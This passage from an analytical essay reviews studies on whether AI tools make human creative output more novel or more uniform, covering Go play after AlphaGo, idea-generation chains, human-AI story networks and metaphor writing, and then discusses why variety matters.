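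Comparing new works with earlier ones is a better way to find a transformation, but it also picks up works that explore a neglected part of an old style. To tell the two apart, someone has to identify a rule that would have excluded the work and show that other people have since stopped following it. That takes time, and a quality test can reject a transformative work too early because raters who prefer familiar text may give a low score to a work that breaks their standards.

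Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, has a borderline case between exploration and transformation. AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, began invading its opponent's corners unusually early, at a spot called the 3-3 point. DeepMind says the move defied conventional theory but proved sound. The rules had always allowed it, so AlphaGo was exploring the game. But the move broke a convention of professional play, so it could also count as transforming the style.

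### Go players after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by 2017 professional Go players could study with similar programs. Their games are recorded, so researchers can compare how the professionals played before and after.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to score each move:

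quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

The earlier a game departed from all previous games in the data, the higher its novelty score. If the first nine moves had occurred in that order before and the tenth made the sequence new, the game scored 60 − 10, or 50.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Games also began to diverge earlier from previously recorded games. Before the programs arrived, the move that made a game new was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the researchers' estimates imply a gap of only 0.09 points. Familiar moves improved as well, but new ones improved more.

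To test whether players had improved only by memorising the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's best choice. The remaining moves had still improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has left the known sequences. They then added 600,000 moves that a program had played against itself to the record of past games, treating them as if they had been played before AlphaGo's victory. Human games still departed from the record earlier than they used to.

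This is the strongest evidence that AI can help people find new approaches that work well. Professionals play their matches without a program to consult, so they evidently retain some of what they learn. But they continue to train with AI between matches, so we can't tell from the records what would happen if they stopped. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

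The same game fails the test of variety, at least in its openings. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

| | Before 2017 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Chance that two games use the same pattern | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
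| Share of the pattern that became most common | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |

The second row shows the collision probability. Before 2017 it was equivalent to having 200 equally common patterns, and afterwards to having 20. The new patterns were better because they gave the two players more equal chances of winning, but players quickly settled on a few of them.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs show which move is best but not why, so learning from them takes skill. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, the less creative writers gained most, perhaps because anyone can use a plot idea.

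Go games can become more novel even as their openings become more alike. Shin and colleagues compared move sequences across the whole board, while Choi and colleagues compared patterns in a single corner. Players who rely on a few popular patterns may still produce new arrangements by playing them in different corners and in a different order. Some of the novelty would then be what Boden calls combinational creativity, which combines familiar ideas in new ways.

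Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans now find the openings repetitive, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the same choice as AI more than 37% of the time. In Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, about 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, but a 37% match isn't in itself a sign of copying.

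Go is also an unusually favourable case for AI, because a game has a winner and a program can estimate how much a move improves the chance of winning. Novelists have no comparable measure for judging which of their strange ideas are sound.

### AI ideas mixed with other people's

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found the clearest gain in variety. Their 844 volunteers, many recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals, suggested 3,414 creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas by creativity. In some groups, all the examples came from earlier participants. In others, a few or many came from GPT-3.5, with or without an AI label.

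Each new idea became an example for the next person in a chain of 20, so the researchers could watch a group's ideas develop. They measured variety with embeddings and used a program to score originality. They had chosen the five objects for which the program's scores best matched people's.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that ideas were more varied in the groups that saw many AI examples. The effect size was 0.26 when the examples were unlabelled and 0.31 when they were labelled, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. Originality didn't change, so the extra variety didn't come from people submitting worse ideas.

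Without AI examples, the ideas in a chain became more alike as people read one another's. The distance between them fell by 0.39 points on a 100-point scale with each step, or about 7 points over the whole chain. With many AI examples, the distance rose very slightly. The AI ideas came from outside the chain, so they probably stopped the group from settling on one theme.

This result passes the variety test, but it doesn't show that the help had to come from AI. Ideas from a different group of people, or from an old book of household tips, might have worked just as well, but no group in the experiment was shown any. The comparison group had also read one another's ideas, so their ideas may have been less varied than those of people working alone. Nobody tested whether participants still produced a wider range of ideas afterwards.

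The participants also saw the model's ideas among other people's, as someone scrolling through a website might, and then wrote their own without asking the model for anything. That may be why the result differs from those of most chatbot experiments, in which people can ask for a finished answer and use it.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gain when people did the writing. For each of eight tasks, they collected 50 answers under each way of dividing the work between a person and a model. When people wrote answers using a model's ideas, their scientific hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, even though they all used the same model. Their short stories were slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the answers, the answers were less varied on both kinds of task.

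That seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's finding that AI suggestions made metaphors more alike. One possible reason is that someone given an idea for a hypothesis still has to develop it, whereas someone given a metaphor has little left to add. But Nguyen and colleagues measured variety with embeddings of the full answers, so some of the gain may reflect differences in people's wording rather than their ideas.

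### Stories passed between people and models

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 879 people and GPT-4o rewrote stories on a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, the contributor at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. One network had only people, one had only GPT-4o and one had both. Every network started with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it.

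A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

| | People | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average creativity | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Change in creativity over the experiment | −0.13 | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| Average variety | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.860 |

The mixed network began about as varied as the people-only network, but its variety rose by 0.098 and it ended as the most varied of the three. GPT-4o's network started out more varied, but its variety fell by 0.034 as its stories turned to dreams, dancing and the cosmos. People kept returning to John, the cat and the keys.

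This looks like enrichment because the people and the model together ended up with more variety than either had alone. But the mixed network's stories were, on average, no more creative than those by people alone, and much less creative than those by GPT-4o alone. Shiiku and colleagues also measured variety by how many words the stories shared, giving rarer words more weight, so their score can't show whether the plots differed as much as the vocabulary.

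A mixture of stories by people and a model can also score well without any collaboration. Suppose two stories by people differ by 0.82 on average, two by GPT-4o by 0.88, and one of each by 0.95. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, an equal mixture would have a variety of 0.90, even if the people and the model had never read each other's work. The gradual rise in the mixed network suggests that mixing alone doesn't explain its variety. A fair comparison would set that network against an equal mixture of stories from the other two.

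The experiment also seems to have run only one network of each kind, since 25 positions over 25 rounds make 625 stories, exactly the number of contributions to the people-only network. One popular story early on could have influenced everything that followed. Repeating the experiment with many networks would show whether the mixed ones usually end up more varied.

The starting story probably put people at a disadvantage too, because they may have taken the instruction to elaborate on it as a reason to keep John and his key. In Li, Hu and colleagues' writing chains, contributors started from open prompts, and people's stories were far more varied than those by AI. Repeated revision made the all-AI stories slightly more varied, but mostly through rewording. For example, in two of the all-AI chains, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter, and only the details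 of his background differ.

### Helping more people say what they mean

A tool could also enrich expression by helping people take part who would otherwise struggle to, even if it gave nobody a new idea. Dong and Yakura found one promising result among non-native speakers who thought of their own metaphors and then used the AI in their first language. This was the only use of AI in the experiment that improved ratings without making the metaphors less varied than those written without AI.

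However, these speakers had chosen to work this way, and readers, not the writers, rated the metaphors. A high rating shows that a metaphor works in English, but it may not express what the writer meant.

Asking the writers isn't enough either, because people in Baumler and colleagues' experiment felt that edited AI drafts represented their style, although the drafts were measurably closer to AI writing. A better test would be to have people record what they mean in their first language and then write it in English, with or without AI. Bilingual judges who didn't know which writers had used AI could then compare the English with the original. If AI brought the English closer to the original for speakers of many languages, that would be good evidence of enrichment, even if the sentences became more alike in style.

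### When convergence does no harm

Some convergence is harmless. Sonnets traditionally have fourteen lines, and most detective stories end by naming the culprit. Readers accept these conventions because a shared form helps them notice what each writer does with it. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that promoting a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a non-standard one.

Research on Go supports a more specific defence. Choi and colleagues found that after AI programs arrived, players spent less time on their opening patterns and more on the later stages, where games diverge and preparation helps little. Agreement about the opening may have freed their attention for the stages where they could still surprise each other. Similarly, a writer who accepts a standard plot might put more effort into the characters.

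Worries about new tools are also old. Plato feared that writing would weaken memory. Schools, printed books and search engines have since spread common forms without making everyone write the same thing.

Sourati and colleagues reply that a model, unlike a school or a book, does the composing itself, and does it for hundreds of millions of people at once.

Dong and Yakura also draw on research into how groups solve problems. Groups often do better when their members aren't all in contact with one another, because early agreement can end the search before anyone finds the best solution. They argue that a population that relies on one family of models is like a group in which everyone listens to the same very persuasive neighbour.

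The size of the audience doesn't by itself show that the harm is large, since the average effect across experiments is small. But the comparison with genre has a weakness, because a model can repeat the same habits in every genre. A sonnet and a detective story restrict different choices, so a culture with both still has plenty of variety. But if thrillers, romances and ghost stories all have a single plotline and a narrator who explains the theme, the differences between genres shrink as well.

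Researchers could test this by comparing stories within and between genres. If detective stories grow more alike but stay as different from romances as before, writers may just be following a stronger convention. If the two genres also move closer together, the defence from genre fails. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect between countries, with AI suggestions making Indian and American essays more alike.

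### Why variety might matter

How much weight each test deserves depends on why variety is valuable. One answer is that variety is useful. Sourati and colleagues quote the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that people come closer to knowing a whole subject by hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". They also cite research in which groups whose members reasoned differently solved problems better than groups of the most able individuals. Dong and Yakura treat varied ideas as a source of innovation.

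Variety in how people write can also carry useful information. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to leave out small words or repeat themselves, and Sourati and colleagues warn that AI polishing could remove these early signs.

Someone who values variety only for its uses might consider the changes in Go since AlphaGo a success so far. Players found better openings, and the old ones are still on record if anyone needs them. But the openings a program rates highest may discourage people from looking for even better ones.

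Others think variety is valuable in itself. Suppose people in two countries each read 50 novels in a lifetime and enjoy them equally. In one country everyone reads the same 50, and in the other no two people read the same book. Suppose the difference never leads to a better novel, a discovery or a wiser decision. If variety matters only for its uses, the second country is no better off. It may be worse off, because its people have no novels in common to talk about. Many people would probably still feel that the first country lacks something, although they may be imagining benefits that the example rules out.

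Adding a million pages of gibberish to a library would increase its variety without improving it, which is a problem for the simplest form of this view. A defender can reply that variety has value only among works worth reading. Quality is then a condition for variety to count, so a gain in one can't simply make up for a loss in the other.

A different view places the value in people expressing themselves. On this view, nothing is lost if ten writers all describe time as a river because that is how each of them thinks of it. But if one of them was thinking of time as a landlord and accepted the river because it was already on the screen, something has gone wrong, even if the river reads better. The source of variety also matters. A chatbot that gave every user a different persona's ideas could make their stories as varied as anyone wanted and still leave each of them with a story they hadn't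 meant to tell.
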